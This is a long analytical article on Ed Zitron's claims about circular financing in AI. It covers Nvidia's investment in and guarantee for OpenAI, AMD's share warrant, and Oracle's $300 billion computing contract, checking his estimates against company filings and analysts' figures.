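# Ed Zitron on Nvidia, Oracle and circular financing in AI deals

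## What circular financing is and what Zitron says is wrong with it

In circular financing, a supplier funds or guarantees a customer that then buys the supplier's products, directly or through others. In 2025 the press began using the term for a series of very large AI deals. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, signed a letter of intent to invest in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Nvidia's rival AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy AMD shares at a fixed price once OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI also contracted to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, a software and cloud company that has to buy chips before it can provide that computing.

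Ed Zitron attacked all of these deals. He founded a public relations firm, writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At* and hosts the podcast *Better Offline*. In the interview *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, Bateman and Zitron (2025), he recalled that he became interested in AI companies' finances in November 2023. OpenAI had just fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff's devotion to Altman struck Zitron as cultish. He looked for what the technology companies earned from AI and found that none would give a figure. Then, in June 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year.

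### One sale, several ways to pay for it

In a hypothetical example, a chip maker sells a customer chips for 35. In an ordinary sale, the customer pays from its earnings or with money from banks and investors who have no stake in the chip maker's sales.

In vendor financing, the chip maker lends or otherwise supplies some of the money, say 10 of the 35. It still reports sales of 35, though only 25 comes from other people's money, and it records the loan as an asset. If the customer goes bankrupt before repaying, the chip maker loses the 10.

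Circular financing includes other arrangements besides that loan. The chip maker can buy 10 of the customer's shares, in which case the customer owes nothing back. It can also pay nothing and promise a bank to cover 10 of the customer's debt. In another version, the customer rents computing from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys the chips. In each case the chip maker has helped bring about its own sale, but this cannot be seen from the sales figure alone.

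A critic can fairly object to counting 10 of the 35, or 29 percent, as real sales, and perhaps less, since the customer might have bought some of the chips anyway. But the other 25 may also depend on the chip maker's investment. If the banks lent that money only because a rich chip maker had put in 10, then the 10 brought about the whole sale. The chip maker can also profit even when it backs a bad customer. Suppose the chips cost 12 to make and the customer would not have bought them without help. The chip maker collects 35, spends 12 on production and 10 on shares, and keeps 13 even if the shares become worthless.

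Round-tripping is a much more serious accusation than circular investment. The chip maker sends a customer 10, the customer sends the 10 back for chips it has no use for, and the chip maker's reported sales rise by 10 with no real economic purpose. Money moves the same way in a circular investment, but a customer that installs the chips and sells computing to the public has made a real purchase, however odd the funding.

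Nvidia denies relying on vendor financing to grow revenue, but it defines the term narrowly. In a late November 2025 memo, which Zitron quotes at length in *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, the company described vendor financing as an arrangement in which customers pay over years, and said its own customers took 53 days on average. Under that definition, buying shares in a customer or providing a guarantee would not count as vendor financing. Nvidia's denial and the charge of circular financing can therefore both be true.

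Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, have tried to count such ties. In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) began with 1,246 AI firms and found 972 investment relationships among them between 2021 and 2025. They called a relationship circular if the two firms also traded with each other at any time in those years. Deals between such pairs made up 16.1 percent of all AI-to-AI deals by number and 46.4 percent by value, so the practice is concentrated in larger deals. In 64 percent of cases the investor was the supplier, which is the pattern Zitron objects to.

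The 46.4 percent includes money from investors with nothing to sell, because Frost and colleagues counted an entire funding round whenever one of its investors also traded with the company. Their definition also does not require the investment to have paid for the purchases. They give innocent reasons for a supplier to finance its customer. A supplier can see how heavily the customer uses its product and how fast the business is growing, so it may judge the risk better than a bank can.

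The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, discussed circular financing in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. Its description centers on guarantees, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a summary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Makers of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, often guarantee the residual value of chips that serve as collateral for a loan. The guarantee makes it easier for a customer to borrow and buy, because the maker covers the shortfall if the chips prove to be worth less than the guaranteed sum. Such loans tie the chip designers and the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google) to much smaller firms, in which the large companies often own shares as well. The Fed described this combination as a "circular financing" dynamic and inferred that the large companies could be far more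 exposed to a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets indicate.

*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed also found more than $1 trillion in leases that had not yet started at seven large companies, including Nvidia and Oracle. Guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered, came to more than $2 trillion. These totals do not measure circular financing, because they include ordinary data center leases even when none of the companies involved owns a share of another.

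It is hard for anyone outside the deals to tell how much customers would buy without the help. In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank warned that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Zitron goes further, because he thinks he can gauge that demand and that there is little of it.

### Lucent and Winstar

*NVIDIA Isn't Enron* takes its precedent from the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, made equipment for telephone and data networks. Its sales to network operators rose from $15.7 billion in fiscal 1997 to $23.6 billion in 1999, partly because it lent money to its customers. Lucent told regulators that it had little choice because its competitors were lending too.

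Drawing on press reports, Zitron describes how loose Lucent's loan terms became. PathNet was a small network company with barely $100 million in equity and $350 million in junk bonds at 12.25 percent interest. Lucent agreed to lend it $440 million, more than the price of the equipment, so PathNet would put no money down and receive some cash as well. With the loan fully drawn, PathNet would have owed about eight dollars for every dollar of equity. Sellers ordinarily book revenue on a financed sale as long as they can expect payment, but Lucent had very little reason to expect it from a borrower like PathNet.

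The largest deal was with Winstar, a start-up that was building a wireless broadband network with small dish antennas. In 1998 Lucent and Winstar signed a $2 billion agreement for equipment and finance. Lucent also guaranteed Winstar $100 million of business, which made each company the other's customer. Winstar's 1999 revenue was between $300 million and $450 million, depending on the source, so the agreement was worth at least four times that. In December 1999 Microsoft and several investment firms invested $900 million in Winstar, and an analyst at the bank Jefferies saw Microsoft's investment as an endorsement of the technology.

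Winstar then missed $75 million in interest payments to Lucent. Lucent cut off the last $400 million of a $1 billion loan, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy on April 18, 2001. It sued Lucent for $10 billion the same day, alleging that Lucent's refusal to lend more had broken their contract and ruined Winstar. A supplier in Lucent's position must either keep lending to a borrower that cannot pay or stop and lose both the loan and the customer.

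Lucent was already in trouble by then. In November 2000 it had admitted to improperly recording $125 million in sales, and a quarterly loss of $1.02 billion and 10,000 layoffs followed. By September 2005 its shares had fallen from a peak of $75 to $2.99, and its workforce had shrunk from 157,000 to 30,500.

Vendor loans explain only part of this. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz puts their peak at $8.1 billion, while Lucent's yearly revenue was above $33 billion. Most of its sales went to customers who paid with other money, but much of that money was also borrowed, and the network operators had laid far more fiber than anyone needed. When credit dried up, the orders stopped, regardless of who had financed them. Lucent illustrates both the risk of a seller lending to its buyers and the risk of an industry depending on investors' money, but it is a better example of the second.

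Zitron does not claim that Nvidia is a second Lucent or that it is committing fraud. He noted that Nvidia had over $56 billion in cash and $8.4 billion in long-term debt, and that as far as he knew it made no loans to CoreWeave. CoreWeave is the best known of the neoclouds, newer companies that buy AI chips, often with debt, and rent them out. Nvidia's memo listed a single guarantee, with a maximum exposure of $860 million. A year later, the Fed described guarantees by chip makers as a frequent practice, which makes the comparison with Lucent less favorable to them on this point.

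### The chain of payments

Zitron's broader argument is about the whole industry and does not depend on a loan from any one supplier. He set it out most fully in July 2026 in a long newsletter, *The OpenAI Bubble*, which traced the money from one company to the next.

The money starts with venture capitalists, who fund AI start-ups. The start-ups pay OpenAI or its competitor Anthropic to use their models. OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on investors, from whom they had raised nearly $300 billion in a few years, by Zitron's count. OpenAI's latest funding round was to bring in $122 billion, of which at least $50 billion had arrived when he wrote.

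The next payment goes to the cloud companies. OpenAI planned to spend at least $50 billion on computing in 2026, which Zitron estimates is over half of the world's spending on AI computing. He sees a market of a few billion dollars at most beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle take the labs' money and spend it, along with a great deal of their own, on chips from Nvidia or Broadcom. The chip companies then pay manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung.

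Much of the money for the chips is borrowed. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, put the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at more than $400 billion in 2025 and projected over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The neoclouds built their business model on borrowing from early on. CoreWeave and its competitors pledge the Nvidia chips they own as collateral for loans, then use the loans to buy more Nvidia chips.

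The chain described here starts with outside investors and ends at a factory in Asia. It becomes circular only when a company further along sends money back toward the start. Microsoft did this in 2023 when it invested $10 billion in OpenAI, most of it, according to Zitron, in credits for Microsoft's own cloud. A chip maker that buys shares in OpenAI creates a longer loop. Even without a loop, ten dollars that an investor gives to a start-up can appear as ten dollars of revenue at OpenAI, again at Microsoft, and again at Nvidia. This is proper accounting, and supply chains in every industry work this way, but anyone who adds up the companies' sales will count the investor's money three times.

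The argument is weakest where it links the labs to the cloud companies' spending. Hyperscalers also buy chips for their own products and can pay for them with profits from advertising, software and retail. Meta is the clearest example, since it doesn't rent a large share of its capacity to OpenAI. Zitron answers that Meta is copying the others, but even if that is its motive, Meta is still spending its own money.

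### Three meanings of inflated demand

Zitron and others who call AI demand inflated can be making at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Circular financing can mean that a seller pays for its own sales. *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* makes this charge against Nvidia's deals with the neoclouds, and singles out Nvidia's promise to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing that CoreWeave cannot sell to others. Zitron takes the promise as a sign of flagging demand, but it could equally be something CoreWeave's lenders required before they would finance an expansion. The sum is only about a tenth of the $63 billion in chips that, by Zitron's figures, Nvidia planned to sell in the following quarter. The charge would matter to Nvidia's revenue as a whole only if it also held for much larger deals, and the planned investment in OpenAI is the obvious one to check.

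Zitron also objects that announced contracts lift share prices although the customer may never fulfill them. Companies report the revenue they have contracted but not yet earned as remaining performance obligations. *The OpenAI Bubble* attributes $748 billion of these obligations at Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to OpenAI, along with at least $70 billion at smaller firms. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. At that rate, the $748 billion alone would take 15 years to work off, so OpenAI can fulfill the contracts on time only if its spending grows enormously. These figures don't show whether the announcements moved share prices, and the Oracle contract is the clearest test of that.

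In the third meaning, the purchases are real and the chips are running, but the money comes from investors who may stop paying. The seller doesn't have to be funding the buyer. This dependence on investors is the main thesis of *The OpenAI Bubble*, and Zitron had already argued it in the 2025 interview, where he said OpenAI spent two or three times its revenue running its models.

It is also the hardest of the three to call misconduct, because nearly every young company spends investors' money before it earns enough from customers. When the interviewer, Jon Bateman, raised this point, Zitron replied that AI had cost far more. He said Amazon's cloud business had burned about $68 billion in today's money over nine years and Uber about $33 billion, while the computing infrastructure for OpenAI alone had cost more than $100 billion. He gives a different figure for Amazon in *The OpenAI Bubble*,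 $29.7 billion in capital spending between 2003 and 2015, also adjusted for inflation, but AI has cost more on either figure.

Scale cannot show whether paying customers will arrive in time. In the interview, Zitron supported his doubts by saying that the models had stopped improving and would stay roughly as they were. The models of 2026 have proved that forecast wrong. His financial argument can still hold without it, but then depends on the AI labs' revenue and costs, and on how long investors are willing to cover the difference.

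## The Nvidia and AMD deals with OpenAI

### The letter of intent

On September 22, 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, a usually nonbinding statement of what two parties plan to agree. OpenAI would build at least 10 gigawatts of data centers filled with Nvidia systems (the industry measures the size of data centers in units of power). Nvidia (2025) said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, paying part of it as each gigawatt went into service. The first gigawatt was to run on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, in the second half of 2026. The companies expected to finalize the details within weeks.

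Four days later, in the podcast *Monologue*, Zitron (2025) stressed that Nvidia had not yet paid OpenAI anything. He also noticed that the announcement tied the money to finished gigawatts, but CNBC reported that OpenAI would get the first $10 billion within about a month of a final contract. Payment on signing could help build the first gigawatt, whose buildings and chips someone else would otherwise have to pay for before Nvidia's money arrived.

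The Information had reported that Nvidia might lease the chips to OpenAI through a separate company, which would buy them from Nvidia and rent them out. Nvidia could then book the sale at once, while OpenAI would pay over several years and whoever funded the separate company would own chips that lose value. Zitron likened the plan to Enron, the energy company that hid debts in separate entities before it collapsed in 2001, though he added that nobody had confirmed the report. Leasing is an ordinary way to pay for expensive equipment, and the comparison would hold only if Nvidia concealed its own stake in the leasing company or secretly promised to cover its losses.

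The technology analyst Benedict Evans took a calmer view of the deal. OpenAI has no older business that generates cash, so it was turning to what the telecom industry had called vendor financing, except that Nvidia would get shares in OpenAI. Evans (2025) suggested, half seriously, that OpenAI would be buying its chips with Google's and Microsoft's money, since Nvidia had first earned that money from them.

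### What a gigawatt costs

Zitron's *OpenAI Needs A Trillion Dollars In The Next Four Years* estimates how much OpenAI and its partners would have to spend to collect the full $100 billion. He based his prices on a site in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe was building 1.2 gigawatts for OpenAI in a $15 billion joint venture. That comes to $12.5 billion per gigawatt for the data center, before chips. Each of the eight buildings was to hold 50,000 Nvidia chips, or about 333,000 per gigawatt. At $60,000 each, the chips add $20 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt therefore costs $32.5 billion, and ten cost $325 billion.

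In October Zitron raised his estimate to $50 billion per gigawatt, explaining in *Where's Your Ed At* that he had left out networking equipment and part of the cost of the power supply. Barclays was then estimating $50 billion to $60 billion, and in August 2026 Nvidia gave the same range for total spending per gigawatt, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). Zitron's first estimate was too low, so he had understated his own case.

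At $32.5 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's $100 billion would cover 31 percent of the cost, and OpenAI and its partners would have to find another $225 billion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, it would cover 20 percent, and they would have to find $400 billion. Zitron was right that the announcement didn't account for most of the money and that many news reports left this out. But it is hard to claim that Nvidia would simply be buying its own chips, because outside lenders and investors would have to pay for most of the project.

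Nvidia's share is larger when measured against the cost of the chips alone. Its $10 billion per gigawatt is half of the $20 billion that Zitron originally gave for chips. Analysts at New Street Research expected $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments for every $10 billion Nvidia invested, which makes Nvidia's share 29 percent. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so it would come out about $16 billion ahead on each $10 billion invested even if its stake in OpenAI became worthless, provided that OpenAI would not have bought the chips anyway.

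Before publishing, Zitron asked Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, whether there was enough capital for the 17 gigawatts that OpenAI had promised by then. Luria said there wasn't enough for all of it, but there was enough to keep going for at least a little while longer. Zitron took this as support for his view that the money did not exist. The second half of Luria's answer is evidence against that view, at least in the short run, because builders don't have to fund all 17 gigawatts at once. They can start with the money for the first few and look for more later.

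Zitron's count of the available money was also too narrow. In the podcast he listed $477 billion at the ten largest private equity funds, perhaps $164 billion in American venture capital and another $150 billion elsewhere. These add up to $791 billion, less than the $850 billion that 17 gigawatts would cost at his later price. He did not separately list the bond market or the profits of the large technology companies, five of which were on course to spend more than $800 billion in 2026.

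### What replaced the $100 billion

Nvidia and OpenAI did not sign the final contract within weeks. In December 2025 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told an investor conference that the two companies still had no definitive agreement, as Fortune (2025) reported. At the end of January 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the $100 billion was "never a commitment". Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of OpenAI's shares in 2026.

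Huang's phrase was accurate, since the announcement had used the words "intends" and "up to". It also supports Zitron's complaint about the coverage. Zitron had put "investing" in quotation marks within days of the announcement and pointed out that the deal was not final. But he had also treated the plan as close to a fiction, and $30 billion, a very large sum, came out of it.

According to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, newspapers reported in July 2026 that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for an OpenAI data center in southern Ohio. Under a second deal that Nvidia was said to be weighing, it would finance chip orders from OpenAI worth $350 billion. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent that morning, and the price of insuring its bonds against default jumped.

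SB Energy, a company backed by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, is developing the site. It has to borrow before it can build, and lenders look at whether the tenant, OpenAI, can pay the rent for decades. Nvidia's backing of OpenAI lets SB Energy borrow on better terms.

The companies signed in August, and the guarantee came to at most $105 billion. Nvidia set out the terms in its quarterly filing:

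- The guarantee supports leases by an OpenAI affiliate for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing in Pike County, Ohio.
- Nvidia has to pay only if the tenant defaults in certain ways, and then only defined portions of the lease and power payments.
- Each part of the guarantee generally takes effect when the corresponding lease begins. There are nine construction phases, and Nvidia expects the first to finish in its fiscal year 2029, which starts around February 2028.
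- The amount should shrink over each phase's 20-year lease. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.
- With limited exceptions, the site will use only Nvidia's AI hardware.

Hong treats the drop from $250 billion to $105 billion as a response to worries about circular financing, but the size of the project may explain much of it. The signed deal covers the first 4.25 gigawatts of a campus that could reach about 8, and Nvidia has an option to support another 3.8. If the $250 billion was meant for the full campus, the amount per gigawatt fell by only about a fifth, from about $31 billion to about $25 billion.

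Exclusivity makes the guarantee a sales tool. Zitron estimated that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including $12.5 billion for the buildings. On those figures, the remaining $37.5 billion to $47.5 billion goes mostly to hardware, and filling 4.25 gigawatts would bring in between $160 billion and $200 billion, most of it for Nvidia. Nvidia is using the guarantee to secure those orders and puts up no cash for it at the start, though it is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

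Huang rejected the charge of circular financing. He said Nvidia was securing long-lived sites where OpenAI could install successive generations of Nvidia chips. In August Kress called Nvidia's investments in its partners low-risk and high-reward, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the company argued that the AI labs were held back by a shortage of computing capacity, not of demand. If that is true, the guarantee will probably cost Nvidia little, because OpenAI will have the revenue to pay its rent.

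Her argument is weaker if demand disappoints. OpenAI would be most likely to default when AI computing was selling badly, and Nvidia's chip sales would probably be falling then too. Nvidia would owe rent on data centers just as it lost the customer they were meant to secure. Nvidia can lose no more on shares than it has already paid for them, but a guarantee can require it to pay out new cash in a bad year.

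Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by October 25, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is weak evidence that the Ohio deal is safe, since its first phase will not open before 2028. The $105 billion guarantee still stood in November, when International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) described it as a maximum exposure, not a debt. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reported that Kress was by then also interim chief executive, because Huang had resigned earlier that month after a personal scandal.

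The need for a guarantee fits Zitron's claim that OpenAI cannot pay for its plans by itself. A tenant with a strong credit rating would not need one, and under the contract the guarantee ends once OpenAI has such a rating. But the guarantee in Ohio covers only rent and power. Somebody else has to pay for the hardware, so Nvidia is not buying its own chips there. The reported $350 billion plan to finance OpenAI's chip purchases would come much closer to Nvidia buying its own chips.

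### AMD's warrant

On October 6, 2025, OpenAI agreed to take 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, starting with 1 gigawatt of the MI450. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy AMD shares, whereas Nvidia had planned to buy shares in OpenAI, its customer.

The warrant covers up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of AMD, at one cent each. OpenAI earns them in stages, as AMD's law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) explained. The first gigawatt gives OpenAI the right to buy the first batch, and other batches follow as purchases grow to 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones. According to xpu.pub's *AMD Inks OpenAI Deal*, OpenAI can claim all 160 million shares only if the price reaches $600.

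AMD closed at $203.71 on the day of the announcement. At that price the full warrant would be worth about $33 billion, and at $600 it would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI would pay only $1.6 million to exercise it, so nearly all of that value would come from AMD's other shareholders, whose stakes shrink when AMD issues the new shares. But a rise from $203.71 to $600 would also make those shareholders more than $600 billion richer, since they hold about 1.6 billion shares.

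One defense of the deal is that the warrant is a volume rebate paid in shares. Suppliers often give large buyers money back, and AMD had to offer something to win a customer away from Nvidia. But this rebate is unusually large. Assuming an average share price of $400, xpu.pub put the cost of the warrant at $64 billion and calculated that AMD would need $128 billion in sales to cover it at a gross margin of 50 percent. If OpenAI bought that much and kept its shares until they reached $600, it would get 75 percent of its money back. At the October price, the same purchases would earn a rebate of about 25 percent.

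The accounting supports the view that the warrant is a rebate. Under American accounting rules, a company that gives a customer shares for buying its products generally treats the shares as a price cut. It values them when it grants them and deducts that value from revenue as the sales come in. AMD's reported sales to OpenAI should therefore be smaller than what OpenAI pays. A later rise in the share price does not increase the deduction, so if the shares reach $600, AMD will deduct much less than the $96 billion that OpenAI receives. xpu.pub instead expected AMD to carry the warrant as a liability and then record an expense when OpenAI exercised it.

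Nvidia makes no such deduction when it invests in OpenAI. As xpu.pub pointed out, it records the shares as an asset and the chips as sales at full price, unless auditors or regulators object. Both companies give a customer something valuable while selling it chips, but only AMD has to reduce its revenue as a result. Nvidia's method therefore gives more reason to worry about inflated sales figures.

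In the circular reading, news of the order lifts AMD's shares, which makes OpenAI's warrant more valuable. OpenAI can sell the shares it earns or borrow against them, and use the money to buy more AMD chips, which may lift the shares again. Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025), in *Dizzying deal delirium*, discussed the AMD deal alongside Nvidia's and wrote that the lines between revenue and equity were blurring among a few powerful companies. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told skeptics they were "thinking too small" about AI, which she expected to bring a decade of growth. She may be right about the growth, but her reply does not address who pays for the chips.

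The AMD deal is circular, but the warrant would fund little of the early spending. OpenAI or a partner has to pay for the first gigawatt before any shares vest. If each gigawatt earned a sixth of the warrant, the first batch of shares would be worth $5.4 billion at the October price, while Zitron estimates that a gigawatt costs $50 billion. The whole warrant would cover 11 percent of the cost of 6 gigawatts at that price, and 32 percent at a share price of $600. AMD pays out no cash, so this money would come from stock market investors who buy the AMD shares from OpenAI.

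Zitron wrote little about this, and he did not discuss the warrant in the free part of his October newsletter. He counted AMD among three chip companies that had made impossible promises to OpenAI and whose shares rose on the news. He also asked where the first gigawatt would go and who would build it.

### The first gigawatts

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had each announced a first gigawatt for OpenAI, due in the second half of 2026. In his most testable claim, Zitron wrote in that newsletter that there was not enough time to build them. None of the three chip makers had named a site. Abilene was taking about two and a half years per gigawatt, and by his reckoning the builders would have had to start at least a year earlier. The Nvidia and AMD gigawatts alone would cost $100 billion, and OpenAI would need much of the money by February 2026.

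Zitron was wrong if he expected the chips themselves to be late. Nvidia announced on November 17, 2026 that Vera Rubin had shipped. It brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) lists CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius among the buyers or hosts. OpenAI is not on that list, but it rents computing from several of these companies, so it may already be using some of the new chips.

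Zitron's argument also has a gap, because he assumed that each gigawatt needed its own new data center. The announcement did not require that, and OpenAI could spread a gigawatt over sites that cloud companies had begun building long before it.

The figures still support Zitron's case on Nvidia. At $37.5 billion to $47.5 billion of hardware per gigawatt, the $20 billion total for all customers through October 25 buys roughly half a gigawatt, so OpenAI could not have had a full gigawatt of Vera Rubin by then. To have one by the end of December, OpenAI would need a large share of everything Nvidia ships in the last two months of the year, and the cloud companies would have to install the systems almost immediately.

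AMD's part of the prediction is harder to judge because AMD promised less. Latham & Watkins said only that the first deployment was "set to begin" in the second half of 2026, so AMD could keep its promise by delivering a small part of the gigawatt before January. The warrant is a stricter test because its first shares vest when the first gigawatt is in place. If they have not vested by the end of the year, Zitron will have been right about the gigawatt, even if AMD has delivered some of it.

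## Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI

OpenAI turned to Oracle to build and equip several gigawatts of data centers. In September 2025 Oracle reported quarterly results that missed analysts' estimates, with revenue up 12 percent to $14.9 billion. But its remaining performance obligations had grown by $317 billion in three months, to $455 billion. Its shares rose 36 percent, their biggest one-day gain ever, and its founder Larry Ellison briefly became the richest man in the world. The Wall Street Journal then reported that about $300 billion of the obligations came from a single five-year contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's annualized revenue had only recently reached $12 billion, as Nolan noted in *Why OpenAI's $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the 'AI bubble'* (2025).

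Companies have to disclose these obligations and may count only signed contracts. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the OpenAI contract "apparently non-binding", but Zitron accepts that Oracle was reporting a real one. The figure still doesn't guarantee income, because a customer can delay, renegotiate or cancel part of a contract, usually for a fee, or run out of money. Oracle also earns nothing until it delivers the computing, and the $455 billion is revenue before the cost of chips and data centers.

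Analysts praised the quarter anyway. John DiFucci of Guggenheim Securities said he was "blown away". The forecast far exceeded what Morningstar's analysts had expected, but they wrote in *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?* that they were fairly confident Oracle would meet it. They added that Oracle would have to spend more on data centers.

In *Oracle and OpenAI Are Full Of Crap*, Zitron accuses the two companies of working together to boost Oracle's stock with a contract that neither could fulfill. He offers no evidence that either company believed the contract was impossible. The announcement clearly did boost the stock, since Oracle's results were disappointing. But by September 2026 the shares had fallen more than 21 percent that year, according to KSL's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*.

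### How much OpenAI would owe

Along with the results, Oracle forecast a total of $381 billion in cloud infrastructure revenue over five fiscal years, which end on May 31. Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, said customers had already signed contracts for most of it, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years*. Zitron divided OpenAI's $300 billion by the $381 billion, got 78 percent, and applied that share to the later years.

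His total includes fiscal 2026, which ended before the contract began. In *OpenAI Could Kill SoftBank and Oracle*, Zitron (2026) later gave the starting date as June 1, 2026. Without the $18 billion for fiscal 2026, OpenAI's share would rise to 83 percent. But a five-year contract that starts in June 2026 runs through fiscal 2031, a year beyond the forecast. If Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue in fiscal 2031 only matched that of fiscal 2030, the five years would total $507 billion and OpenAI's share would be 59 percent.

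| Fiscal year | Oracle's forecast | OpenAI at Zitron's 78% | OpenAI at 59%, from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $18 billion | $14 billion | none |
| 2027 | $32 billion | $25 billion | $19 billion |
| 2028 | $73 billion | $57 billion | $43 billion |
| 2029 | $114 billion | $89 billion | $67 billion |
| 2030 | $144 billion | $112 billion | $85 billion |

The correction cuts the 2030 bill by about a quarter. It hardly weakens Zitron's objection that OpenAI cannot pay, because $85 billion is still more than six times what OpenAI earned in 2025. The contract averages $60 billion a year, while in 2025 Zitron estimated the entire global market for AI computing at about $40 billion.

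OpenAI's leaked projections showed it burning $115 billion through 2029. Zitron estimated over $290 billion, and he suspected OpenAI of leaving out the Oracle contract. The same projections included $350 billion of spending on computing through 2030, which could have covered the contract but would have left very little for OpenAI's other suppliers.

Zitron also objected that Oracle could not build the capacity in time. CNBC had linked the new obligations to 4.5 gigawatts of planned data centers. Vantage Data Centers was going to borrow $38 billion for two of the sites, in Texas and Wisconsin, and as far as he could tell, work had started on only one. He saw no way for Oracle to provide $70 billion of computing in fiscal 2027. But Oracle had forecast only $32 billion for that year, from all customers, and its $73 billion forecast was for 2028.

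### The $340 billion estimate

In *How OpenAI Kills Oracle*, published in April 2026, Zitron counted 7.1 gigawatts of sites that Oracle and its partners were building for OpenAI in Texas, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Michigan. The sites are part of Stargate, a program that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced at the White House in January 2025. Zitron estimated that the sites would cost $340 billion and bring in about $75 billion a year, all of it from OpenAI.

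Zitron's podcast episode of the same title (2026) contains most of the arithmetic. Jerome Darling, an analyst at TD Cowen, had estimated $44 million per megawatt, including $30 million for computing equipment. That gives $312 billion for 7.1 gigawatts. The $340 billion comes from using $48 million per megawatt instead, which Zitron based on sources familiar with the site in Abilene, Texas. Each of the eight buildings there holds about $2.43 billion of Nvidia hardware, or $19.4 billion in all. His sources expected the first two buildings to cost up to $10 billion to construct, so constructing all eight would cost about $40 billion. With the hardware, the whole site comes to $59 billion.

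Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives a much lower estimate of $31.2 billion. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. The difference matters because OpenAI's contract lasts five years. Zitron expects Abilene to earn about $10 billion a year, from which Oracle has to pay some $2.1 billion for rent and power. Before interest and staff costs, Oracle would need more than seven years to recover the money at Zitron's estimate and four at Epoch's. If the same ratio held at the other sites, the $340 billion would fall to about $180 billion.

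Oracle would not spend all of that itself, since developers such as Vantage and Crusoe pay for much of the construction with borrowed money and recover it through rent. But Oracle would still owe rent after OpenAI's commitment ended. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* that Oracle had leased Abilene for 15 years while OpenAI had signed up for five. They still called the lease a "genius play" because they expected OpenAI to become a giant and stay with Oracle.

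### Where the circle closes

Oracle's contract with OpenAI becomes circular financing through Nvidia. Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI's shares in 2026, OpenAI can pay that money to Oracle, and Oracle buys Nvidia's chips. The contract is not circular by itself, because Oracle does not lend OpenAI money or invest in it.

That loop is small compared with the project's cost. Darling estimates that computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost, which would be around $230 billion of Zitron's $340 billion. Even if OpenAI passed Nvidia's whole investment on to Oracle, the money would pay for only 13 percent of the equipment. The rest has to come from OpenAI's customers and other investors, and from the banks and bondholders who lend to Oracle and its landlords. The Oracle contract is therefore a much better example of an industry that depends on patient investors than of a seller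 financing its own sales.

### What Oracle has built

Abilene is the only Stargate site in operation. In September 2025 the partners planned to finish its last six buildings by mid-2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. By April 2026 only two of the eight buildings were running, and Zitron's sources told him that the site would not be complete before April 2027.

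Construction then sped up. On September 10, 2026, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said the company had delivered six buildings, with 618 megawatts for computing equipment out of a planned 824. Oracle gave no date for the last two, but Epoch AI estimates from the pace of the earlier buildings that they began operating around November 1. Oracle missed its mid-2026 target, but if Epoch is right, Zitron's sources were about five months too pessimistic.

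Abilene is a poor test of the $300 billion contract, though. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that Oracle had already booked its Abilene deals with OpenAI, so the jump in obligations that September must have come from other sites. These are much further behind:

- In Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI expects the tenth building to open in November 2028. The site got a permit for a gas plant large enough to power it only in November 2026, according to Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way*. The previous permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs.
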